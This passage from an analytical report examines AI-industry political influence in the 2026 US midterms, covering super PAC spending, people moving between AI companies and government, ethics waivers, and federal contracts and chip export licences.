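Several politicians have openly defied AI super PACs and their funders. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who opposed even a three-year ban on state AI rules, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his June contest for a state Senate seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Byron Donalds, the Republican for whom Leading the Future spent over $2 million in Florida, backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. But reporters are more likely to notice open defiance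 than a legislator who quietly decides not to write a bill.

### The New York primary

The networks' largest fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th House District, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside groups of all kinds spent over $40 million on the race, more than in any other House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

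Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores, since Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher was already expected to win and that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had put $10 million behind him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters who wanted stricter rules had another option. If neither network had spent anything, Bores might have done worse, or he might have done better if attacks hurt a candidate more than praise helps.

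Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result. A critic quoted by Axios took this to mean that the network knew it was not responsible, but it may just have wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The race also damaged the network. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the super PAC's named funders, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. A new super PAC called Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, launched in June to oppose candidates the AI industry supports.

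Bores, who sponsored a strict AI law, faced $8 million in opposition spending and lost, which might frighten other legislators. But he also received $15 million in support, and legislators who expect similar help have less reason to be afraid. Public First's money may therefore have weakened the deterrent even though he lost.

### Win rates and safe seats

After the November election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won (85%). News organisations had not yet called two of the races, so the total could rise to 43 (90%). Ten of the 17 candidates whom Public First supported won (59%).

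These rates are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because the two chose different kinds of race. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. American incumbents usually win (96.6% of the time in 2024, according to the LPE Project), so a network that supported only safe incumbents would have a high win rate even if its money had no effect.

Win totals can be misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that one network supports 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in close races, each with a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 wins in 48 races. A second network supports five candidates in safe seats, with the same 97% chance, and 12 in close races, each with a 45% chance. It should expect about ten wins in 17 races. The second network has a far lower overall win rate, even though it does much better in close races.

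The writer Molly White, who tracks political spending by crypto and AI companies, counts competitive races separately. She defines these in *Election results* as races that forecasters rate as a toss-up or as leaning to one party. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

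Most of this was crypto money, and more than $64 million of the total went to the fight against Brown. White lists only about $7 million in AI spending across the nine defeats, and none in three of them (Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin). Her count also puts both AI networks on the same side. Public First supported the loser in Alabama's 2nd District but counted the Democratic victory in Colorado's 8th as a success.

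Four competitive races were still undecided when White wrote. In one, Montana's 1st District, Republican Aaron Flint later conceded, although American Mission had spent $590,000 on him. In another, California's 34th, Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost to a challenger whom Guardrails Alliance supported, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The table lists some of the contested seats where the two networks spent money, using figures from Sataua and White. The sums for Buckhout and Marques are from their primaries. In Colorado, Public First spent its $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent.

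| Candidate | Seat | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied PAC | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
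| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 | Won |

Both Democrats won and five of the six Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicted the result better than which network supported them. In Florida's 25th District the networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican.

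### The totals for South Carolina

Graham, a Republican senator, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. According to Sataua, two committees spent a combined $4,801,981 supporting him. They were American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, puts American Mission's share at about $2.7 million. That leaves about $2.1 million for Building the Future.

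Miller and colleagues attribute all $4.8 million to Building the Future, which they say is closely linked to Leading the Future and spends through two arms. They seem to have included American Mission under that name. White reports nearly $4.1 million, and NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million, a figure Sataua took from White's tracker. The two totals probably reflect different updates of the same data, since committees report last-minute spending in separate notices that trackers need time to add. The best estimate for both committees together is about $4.8 million.

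### What voters thought of AI

By election day the public had turned against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit reported that voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centre construction, and Stan counts 40 defeats for data centres in 41 ballot measures. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Brown made data centres and energy costs a central issue against Jon Husted, who had attended many data centre opening ceremonies.

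The exit poll shows what voters thought about AI, not how much those views affected their votes. Someone can distrust AI but choose a candidate because of petrol prices. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune in June that he wasn't convinced AI was a top priority for voters. Local ballot measures are better evidence on data centres because people voted on that question alone.

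### Why the national swing hides the effect of the money

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The National Memo, a partisan site, reported in *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* that Republicans lost nine Senate seats and that a recount in Minnesota gave Democrats their 260th of 435 House seats.

AI was only one of many possible reasons for the midterm results. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times reports. In Weekend Reading's *Midterms Debrief with G. Elliott Morris*, the pollster describes a swing towards Democrats in nearly every group of voters. Many people who had abandoned Trump also gave immigration or his personal conduct as reasons.

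Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and Graham lost it by more than four, a change of over 22 points. Even if the AI money gained or cost her two points, it did not change who won. Building the Future spent money on the race mainly because she was in trouble, entering in the final weeks, when a seat that Republicans had considered safe began to look doubtful. Because this kind of money goes to candidates who are already weak, it can seem to hurt them when it doesn't, just as lobbying can seem to hurt companies that were already in trouble.

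To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher would need a good estimate of how each race would have gone without it. If the researcher had estimates for 12 races, each typically wrong by five points in either direction, averaging across the races would reduce the error to about 1.4 points. The researcher could still reliably detect only an effect of about four points or more, and a much smaller effect could decide a close election.

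The real estimates were worse than this because their errors went in the same direction, and averaging more races does not remove an error they all share. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, says the result was a little over four points better for Democrats than public information had suggested.

Logan Phillips, an election forecaster, told Gioino that outside spending had long been a poor predictor of results in his model. Donations from individuals predicted success much better, but people tend to give to candidates they already like. Outside spending can affect results without predicting the winner, because groups on both sides spend most on the closest races.

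### How far public opinion limits election money

The clearest sign of a limit is that the networks held back. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had $34 million in cash across its network. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

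Leading the Future has given a different reason for concentrating on primaries, which it considered a better place to build candidates' name recognition and influence those candidates' approach to AI, according to UA.News, relaying a report by TechCrunch. Fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, and in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. White's election-night figures fit this view. Crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, although they often supported candidates who were likely to win anyway.

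Donating to likely winners can also help donors even if it doesn't change the election result. White calls it a strategy to buy or reward loyalty and improve the donors' win rate. The earlier research on meetings suggests that donors can at least meet with more senior people. But legislators may still disagree with the donors who supported them. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, for example, has called for federal "guardrails" on AI.

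Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than AI money. That is plausible for a vote that makes the news, but less certain for a technical amendment or a bill that never reaches a vote. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to block a bill. The same rule makes it hard for Leading the Future to win the national standard it wants, and until Congress passes that standard, states can keep writing their own laws.

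Heavy spending can also succeed where voters are less united. In California, opponents of a proposed one-off tax on billionaires' wealth, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million. They outspent its supporters 250 to one, and on election night the measure looked likely to fail. Doubts about the tax may have mattered as much as the advertising, and the measure did not concern AI.

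Both AI networks also depend on money from the technology industry. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with help from Public First. Their victories are a setback for Leading the Future, but they don't prove that voters have freed AI policy from company influence. The policies Anthropic favours may be better for the public, suit Anthropic, or both, and the election results don't show which.

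Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028. The Democratic National Committee has proposed requiring presidential candidates to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups in order to join its primary debates, but it can't stop the groups from running them. Voters are a weaker check on gifts to Trump, because he was not on the ballot in 2026 and cannot run for another term.

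## People moving between AI companies and government

The president appoints the officials who run AI policy from day to day. Some of them come from AI companies or from firms that invest in AI, and some join such companies when they leave government.

People move between AI companies and government in four ways. A company leader may take a government post, as Elon Musk did in 2025, or may advise the government while still running the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does. Investors and company staff also take office, as the venture capitalist David Sacks did when he became the White House's AI adviser. And officials leave government to work for AI companies, as the former British chancellor George Osborne did when he joined OpenAI. Although former officials no longer have any authority, they know people in government who do.

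| Person | Company post | Public post | Dates in public post | Company interests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Controls xAI, SpaceX and Tesla | Leader of the Department of Government Efficiency | January to May 2025 | Control of his companies |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | PCAST member | Since March 2026 | Still runs Meta |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | PCAST member | Since March 2026 | Still runs Nvidia |
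| David Sacks | Partner, Craft Ventures | White House AI and crypto adviser, PCAST co-chair | Adviser January 2025 to March 2026 | 449 AI-related stakes, held directly or through his firm |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former partner, Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI policy adviser | From 2025, preparing to leave in June 2026 | – |
| Michael Kratsios | Formerly at Thiel Capital and Scale AI | White House science adviser, PCAST co-chair | Since 2025 | – |
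| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Director, Office of Personnel Management | Since 2025 | – |
| Emil Michael | Former chief business officer, Uber | Pentagon technology chief | Since 2025 | – |
| Katrina Mulligan | National security partnerships, OpenAI | Senior Defense Department official | Biden administration | Joined after leaving office |
| Rishi Sunak | Adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft | British prime minister | 2022 to 2024 | Joined after leaving office |
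| George Osborne | OpenAI for Countries | British chancellor | 2010 to 2016 | Joined after leaving office |

A dash means the accounts of the move cited here do not give the person's holdings. The person may still have had some.

### What the ethics law requires

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. It treats the finances of an official's spouse, business partners and outside employer as the official's own. The ban covers decisions about particular companies or defined groups of companies, such as a contract for one supplier or an export rule for chipmakers. It doesn't cover policy aimed at the whole population, so an official who owns shares can still work on a general tax cut.

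An official with a conflict of interest can stay out of the decision, sell the asset or get a waiver. Whoever appointed the official may grant a waiver after finding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites this provision in connection with Sacks's waiver. For temporary appointees on an advisory committee such as PCAST, the appointing official can instead certify that the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

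The waiver test can let a very rich official keep large investments. A $1 million stake is 0.05% of a $2 billion fortune, so the White House could plausibly say that it would not sway an official that rich. But $1 million is more than most federal officials earn in several years, and hundreds of such stakes would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Musk and Sacks both served as special government employees, a status the law reserves for people who work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Unlike ordinary employees, they can accept private pay for their government work, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) explains in a letter to Sacks. Any day with more than trivial work counts towards the limit. Someone who works five days every two weeks reaches 130 days in a year, and could do the job year after year without breaking the rule.

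Outsiders often can't check how well the system works. CREW, a Washington ethics watchdog, points out in *If White House employees are working for free* that not all special government employees have to publish their finances. In March 2025, eight senators introduced a bill that would make agencies enforce the 130-day limit, list certain temporary appointees in a public database and release their financial disclosures (U.S. Senate, 2025).

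### Elon Musk in government

Elon Musk has held a more prominent job in the American government than any other leader of a frontier AI company. He was Trump's largest donor in 2024, and in January 2025 he began to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body. He controlled xAI the whole time he held the job. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), he worked with the budget director, Russell Vought, to cut the federal workforce and to bring AI into everyday government work.

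Musk's legal authority was unclear. In February 2025 a White House official told a federal court that he was a senior adviser who had no power to make government decisions himself. Weeks later, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. An adviser without formal power can still settle a question if officials believe he speaks for the president. Such an adviser is hard to hold to account because the Senate never confirmed him and someone else signs the decisions.

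The White House said that Musk would identify his own conflicts of interest and excuse himself, as a reporter reminded him at an Oval Office appearance that Democracy Now! covered. Congressional Democrats asked officials to enforce the ethics laws in his case. His conflicts went well beyond shares in a few suppliers. An agency that replaced staff with AI would need a model, and xAI sold one of the few candidates. He could also have learned which records agencies held and what software they planned to buy. Outsiders could not tell whether he had stayed out of such matters unless the White House published a list of his recusals.

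*How Silicon Valley’s influence in Washington benefits the tech elite* (Bellan, 2025) counts more than three dozen employees, allies and investors of Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey who joined federal agencies in the first four months of Trump's term. Thiel co-founded the data company Palantir, and Luckey founded the defence company Anduril. Bellan writes that these appointees helped direct billions of dollars in contracts to the four men's companies. The count is good evidence of access, but the claim about contracts needs more support because some of these companies had sold to the government for years.

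Musk stepped back in May 2025. If he had worked every day from the inauguration, his 130 days would have run out on 29 May. The Revolving Door Project says that his associates stayed on at DOGE and in the budget office. A post like this depends on one person's goodwill, and Musk and Trump quarrelled publicly within days of his departure. But by 2026 Musk was again successfully lobbying the president on AI rules, without a government job.

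The feedback loop would require Musk's time in office to have made xAI stronger than its rivals. None of these accounts identifies a decision he made in government that had this effect. But his case shows that a frontier company's leader can acquire wide influence over federal agencies within weeks, without a Senate vote and without giving up his company.

### What David Sacks sold and what he kept

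Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto adviser in December 2024. Sacks took the job on condition that he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. He was unpaid, and later called it an honour to have "a foot in each one of these worlds", according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reported in March that David Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. In June, Axios (2025) described a White House memo under which he was selling his stakes in companies that build the main AI models or run the largest data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He also sold his stake in Amazon. According to Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*, he gave up a stake in the chip start-up Groq before it announced a licensing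 deal with Nvidia.

The White House granted him two waivers for his remaining investments. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, the crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning decisions that affect a whole industry rather than one named company. He could therefore work on general rules for digital assets while he still had money in them.

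The Times found that Sacks, directly or through Craft, had kept 708 technology investments, of which 449 had ties to AI. One waiver classed only 11 of those 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. Much of the difference depends on what counts as an AI company. By 2025 many software start-ups advertised some AI feature, so 449 probably overstates how many would gain much from AI policy. But 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names, so the waiver should have listed at least 30 more as AI interests. The White House also wrote that many of the software companies were likely to use AI in their core business eventually.

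The White House also said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. That can be true even though he kept 449 stakes, because the percentage excludes every company that the White House had decided would not raise a conflict. The public filings don't give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales, so it is impossible to work out whether he gained or lost overall.

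Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the "conflict of interest narrative is false", that he had followed the rules, and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which types of AI investment he should sell. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes him saying on his podcast that the sales had come "at a substantial cost to my net worth". Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. The campaign group Public Citizen called on him to resign.

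The ethics office's approval is less reassuring because the office was less independent than it could have been. The Lever notes that Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver. Even so, Sacks's critics have not shown that he broke the law. A valid waiver permits what section 208 would otherwise forbid, so the stronger complaint is that the White House made the terms too generous.

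The missing dates matter for judging his work on chip exports. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Hoffman says none of his holdings benefited. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) says he held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Both statements could be true if he sold that stake before the deal, but outsiders can't check this without the date of the sale.

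A merger can also give an investor a new stake in a company whose shares it has sold. Craft's portfolio includes a stake in SpaceX, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, and SpaceX has since bought xAI. Craft had sold its xAI shares, but it now has an indirect stake in the company.

Sacks's government job had some benefits that would not appear in a list of his shares. His podcast, *All-In*, planned to host the July 2025 forum at which Trump unveiled an AI plan that Sacks had helped write. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each and offered access to a private reception. Two people told the Times that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, intervened so that the podcast would not be the only host. Hoffman said that the podcast lost money on the event and that the reception never took place.

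Warren and seven other members of Congress asked in September 2025 whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit. He would have passed it on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said that it counted only the days he worked as adviser. It had not published a count when Warren wrote. The law counts days worked, so Sacks would have complied if he averaged two and a half days a week. His 14 months in the post therefore do not prove that he broke the limit, though critics sometimes cite them as proof.

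Sacks gave up the adviser's job in March 2026 but remained co-chair of PCAST. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June he was stepping back from daily involvement, Krishnan was preparing to leave, and influence was passing to a wider group of officials. The suspicion continued, and the Journal reports that some administration officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, though it doesn't say what they found.

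### Kratsios, Kupor and Michael

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was once chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm, and between the two Trump administrations he was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He helped Sacks with the 2025 AI plan. He is also central to the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 presidential order that directs him and the Energy Department to use data from the national laboratories to speed up research with AI.

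Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Krishnan came from the same firm. According to the Revolving Door Project, the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Trump's Florida home, helping to choose staff and discussing policy. Helping to choose staff is a direct form of bureaucratic influence, but his statement doesn't establish that he picked either man.

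Emil Michael, formerly chief business officer of Uber, is under secretary of defense for research and engineering, which makes him the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the three came from a company that trains frontier models, so their careers are weak evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has placed its own people in the administration, and better evidence that Trump recruits from venture capital and technology firms.

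Former investors in government do not always take the industry's preferred position. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an October interview in which Kupor opposed a broad slowdown in AI development but said that the government would not simply wait for companies to tell it "they've done their work". He also discussed outside security audits whose results officials could verify.

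### The Super Intelligence Force

Kupor and Michael are now vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal AI policy. Trump announced the force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is the other vice chair. The members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are external participants, according to the Hindustan Times.

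The Force will examine risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. Under its charter, as described in press reports, it will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It set up three committees at its first meeting, on 15 October, according to CNA. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a separate group on the White House accord.

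The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles. If that period began at the first meeting, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The report should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. Clayton says that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Representative Lori Trahan has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

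Sacks will lead the Force's risk study. Trump has also asked PCAST for a report on AI risks, and the two may be the same. Sacks has already said in September, of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also told a Politico event that existing liability and fraud laws were largely sufficient for now. Many experts begin a study with a view, and a finding that contradicted his own would be more persuasive. But whoever writes the study decides which risks it covers, and Sacks's firm owns stakes in many companies that stricter rules could affect.

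### Who sits on PCAST

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members: Zuckerberg, Huang, Andreessen, Sergey Brin, Lisa Su, Michael Dell, Larry Ellison, Safra Catz, David Friedberg, Fred Ehrsam, Bob Mumgaard, Jacob DeWitte and John Martinis. Sacks and Kratsios co-chair the council. It may have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more.

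The Revolving Door Project says that 12 of the 13 are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes careers that support the first part of that claim, that the 12 are executives or venture capitalists, if former executives count. For example, Brin is a former president of Alphabet, and Friedberg used to run an agricultural technology company. The exception is Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

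Eight of the 12 clearly have large interests in AI. Zuckerberg's and Brin's companies train frontier models, Huang and Su run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, Dell sells servers, Ellison and Catz are at the data-centre company Oracle, and Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. The other four members' interests are less clear. DeWitte and Mumgaard run nuclear power companies, which could profit from AI's demand for electricity without owning any part of an AI business. Ehrsam co-founded the crypto exchange Coinbase and now runs a neurotechnology start-up, and Friedberg is a technology investor who co-hosts Sacks's podcast. The Revolving Door Project doesn't itemise the investments behind its figure in either of its two articles, so it is safer to say that 12 members come from business and at least eight of them have large interests in AI.

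Zuckerberg is the only person on the list who runs a frontier AI company. Brin also counts as a leader of one, since he co-founded Google and still holds a large share of Alphabet's votes, although Sundar Pichai manages the company. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. It includes Zuckerberg and Huang, who, along with Sacks, are among the people who most often urge Trump to regulate AI lightly. The company leaders who have called for a slower pace do not have seats, so they cannot argue against this view from within the group.

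The council had a different makeup in Trump's first term, when eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Taylor writes that the councils of Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden had a similar balance, and that their industry members usually ran research or technology departments. A head of research may know as much about AI as the chief executive but has less reason to treat a meeting with the president as a sales opportunity.

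In his order setting up the council, Trump asked for "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The members have expertise. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis has a Nobel Prize, according to the academy's *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). There is less diversity of perspective among the members, though that could change as the White House fills more of the empty seats.

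### Officials who join AI companies

People move from government to AI companies at least as often as the reverse. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who have gone to work for AI companies, their investors, their lobbyists or related firms. OpenAI has hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine.

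Many former officials at AI companies work on the same subjects they handled in government. At OpenAI, Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, leads national security partnerships with the government, according to the Revolving Door Project. The company also hired two people from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories, one of whom had helped direct a $39 billion portfolio. Joel Meyer put together the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Tarun Chhabra joined Anthropic from the National Security Council.

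Few of these people can gain access to the Trump administration simply because they worked for Biden. But they know how agencies buy software and assess threats, and some may return to office under the next Democratic president. The Revolving Door Project worries most about that return, because an official who expects to move back and forth between government and industry has two reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

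The best-known British cases involve more senior politicians. As prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the institute that tests models for the British government. In October 2025, about 15 months after leaving office, he became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that then reviewed such appointments told him not to lobby the government on their behalf until two years after he left office, and he said he would give his pay to charity. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead OpenAI for Countries, the programme through which it negotiates AI projects with national governments. He had left government more than nine years earlier, so the two-year restriction no longer applied.

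A ban on lobbying restricts only part of what a former prime minister can offer a company. Sunak can explain how heads of government think and which arguments persuade them, and he does not need to contact ministers to do so. Osborne's job at OpenAI is to deal with governments, so the company is presumably paying for his standing with them as well as his judgement.

### The case for hiring from the industry

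Fortune (2025) defends Sacks by suggesting that an investor with a decade's experience of AI is a better person to shape the country's policy than someone like Senator Orrin Hatch, who at 84 asked Zuckerberg in a 2018 hearing how Facebook made money. It puts Sacks's fortune at about $2 billion and says self-enrichment is unlikely to be his main aim, but accepts that he and his friends will benefit from the administration's policies.

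The shortage of knowledge extends beyond the White House. An agency that wants to use AI needs people who can judge whether a product is as useful as its seller claims, and most of those people work in the industry. Someone who has run large software projects may get a system into use in months, when a department would otherwise take years. Former officials who join AI companies can explain to engineers what a secure government system requires.

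This argument supports hiring people from the industry more strongly than it supports letting them keep their investments. A government could offer higher salaries for technical posts, hire engineers who agree to sell their stakes, or restrict those who don't to subjects where they have nothing to gain. Each option has drawbacks. Some candidates would refuse, and founders often can't sell shares in a private company quickly. Selling shares also wouldn't address the objection of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment" rather than the conflicts. People who have spent their careers building an industry may sincerely believe in it even after selling their shares.

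### Counting moves and tracing decisions

The Revolving Door Project found its 100 officials by searching AI companies for people who had worked for Biden. This method can show that many officials moved, but not whether the number is unusual. Suppose 4,000 people held comparable posts under Biden, so that the 100 made up 2.5% of them. That share would look small if law firms had hired 10%, but it would suggest a sharp rise if technology companies had hired only 0.5% of Obama's officials. The project's tracker includes no such comparison. The project also acknowledges that cuts under Trump may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay.

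It is also hard to tell from records of appointments whether an appointee changed a decision. Sacks argued for an order against state AI laws, and Trump signed one in December 2025. But Michigan Public reports that the idea had been shelved the first few times he proposed it, and OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same thing for months. Trump may also have chosen Sacks because they already agreed. Sacks did change a decision in May 2026, when he talked Trump out of an order on AI oversight. He had given up the adviser's post two months earlier, so his access to Trump evidently mattered more than his title.

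Dated drafts, calendars and testimony from other officials would be better evidence, because they could show what the policy was before an appointee intervened. Recusal lists would also help. If an agency consistently treated an appointee's former company better in decisions he took part in than in similar ones he recused himself from, shared beliefs alone would not easily explain the difference.

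## Contracts, permits and government pressure on AI companies

Lobbyists and friendly appointees are useful to a company only if the decisions they influence benefit it. Since 2025, the federal government has given AI companies military agreements, access to civilian agencies, help with data centre sites, and licences to sell chips abroad. Most published figures show what a company might eventually receive, which can be far more than it has been paid.

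### What the companies have received

| Benefit | Date | Headline figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | June and July 2025 | $200 million each | The most the Pentagon may pay |
| Civilian access deals with the same four companies | August and September 2025 | $1 or less | A nominal introductory price |
| Stargate data-centre venture | January 2025 | $500 billion | Private investment planned over four years |
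| Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers | By May 2026 | Nearly 880,000 chips | Permission to export, not sales |

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office dates from July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon owes money only for work it orders, up to $200 million. When it announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of that agreement's $200 million ceiling. Later orders may have added to that, but even the full $200 million would equal only about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

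Access to secret work may be worth more to the companies than the payments. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects. A newcomer would probably wait as long, so a clearance partly protects its holder from competition.

The civilian deals bring in almost no revenue. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic and OpenAI each charged $1, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. The companies presumably hope that civil servants will get used to their products and that agencies will later pay full price.

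Stargate is a private project, though it is often mistaken for a government programme because Trump announced it at the White House with Altman beside him. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to invest or raise the $500 billion. The federal government has helped data centres mostly by offering land and speeding up permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to issue permits for large data centres faster and to make federal land available, and the Energy Department picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Developers still pay for the buildings. Contract databases don't record the value of a faster permit, although opening a large data centre a year early could easily be worth more than a Pentagon agreement.

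Winning a favour from government can still leave a company dependent on officials, as Nvidia's chip exports to China show. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip there. It relented in August, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from those sales. When Trump approved the more powerful H200 in December, he set the government's share at 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had won the approval he had lobbied for, but US officials could still withhold the licences, and the sales also depended on China letting the chips in.

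### How a supplier gains a hold

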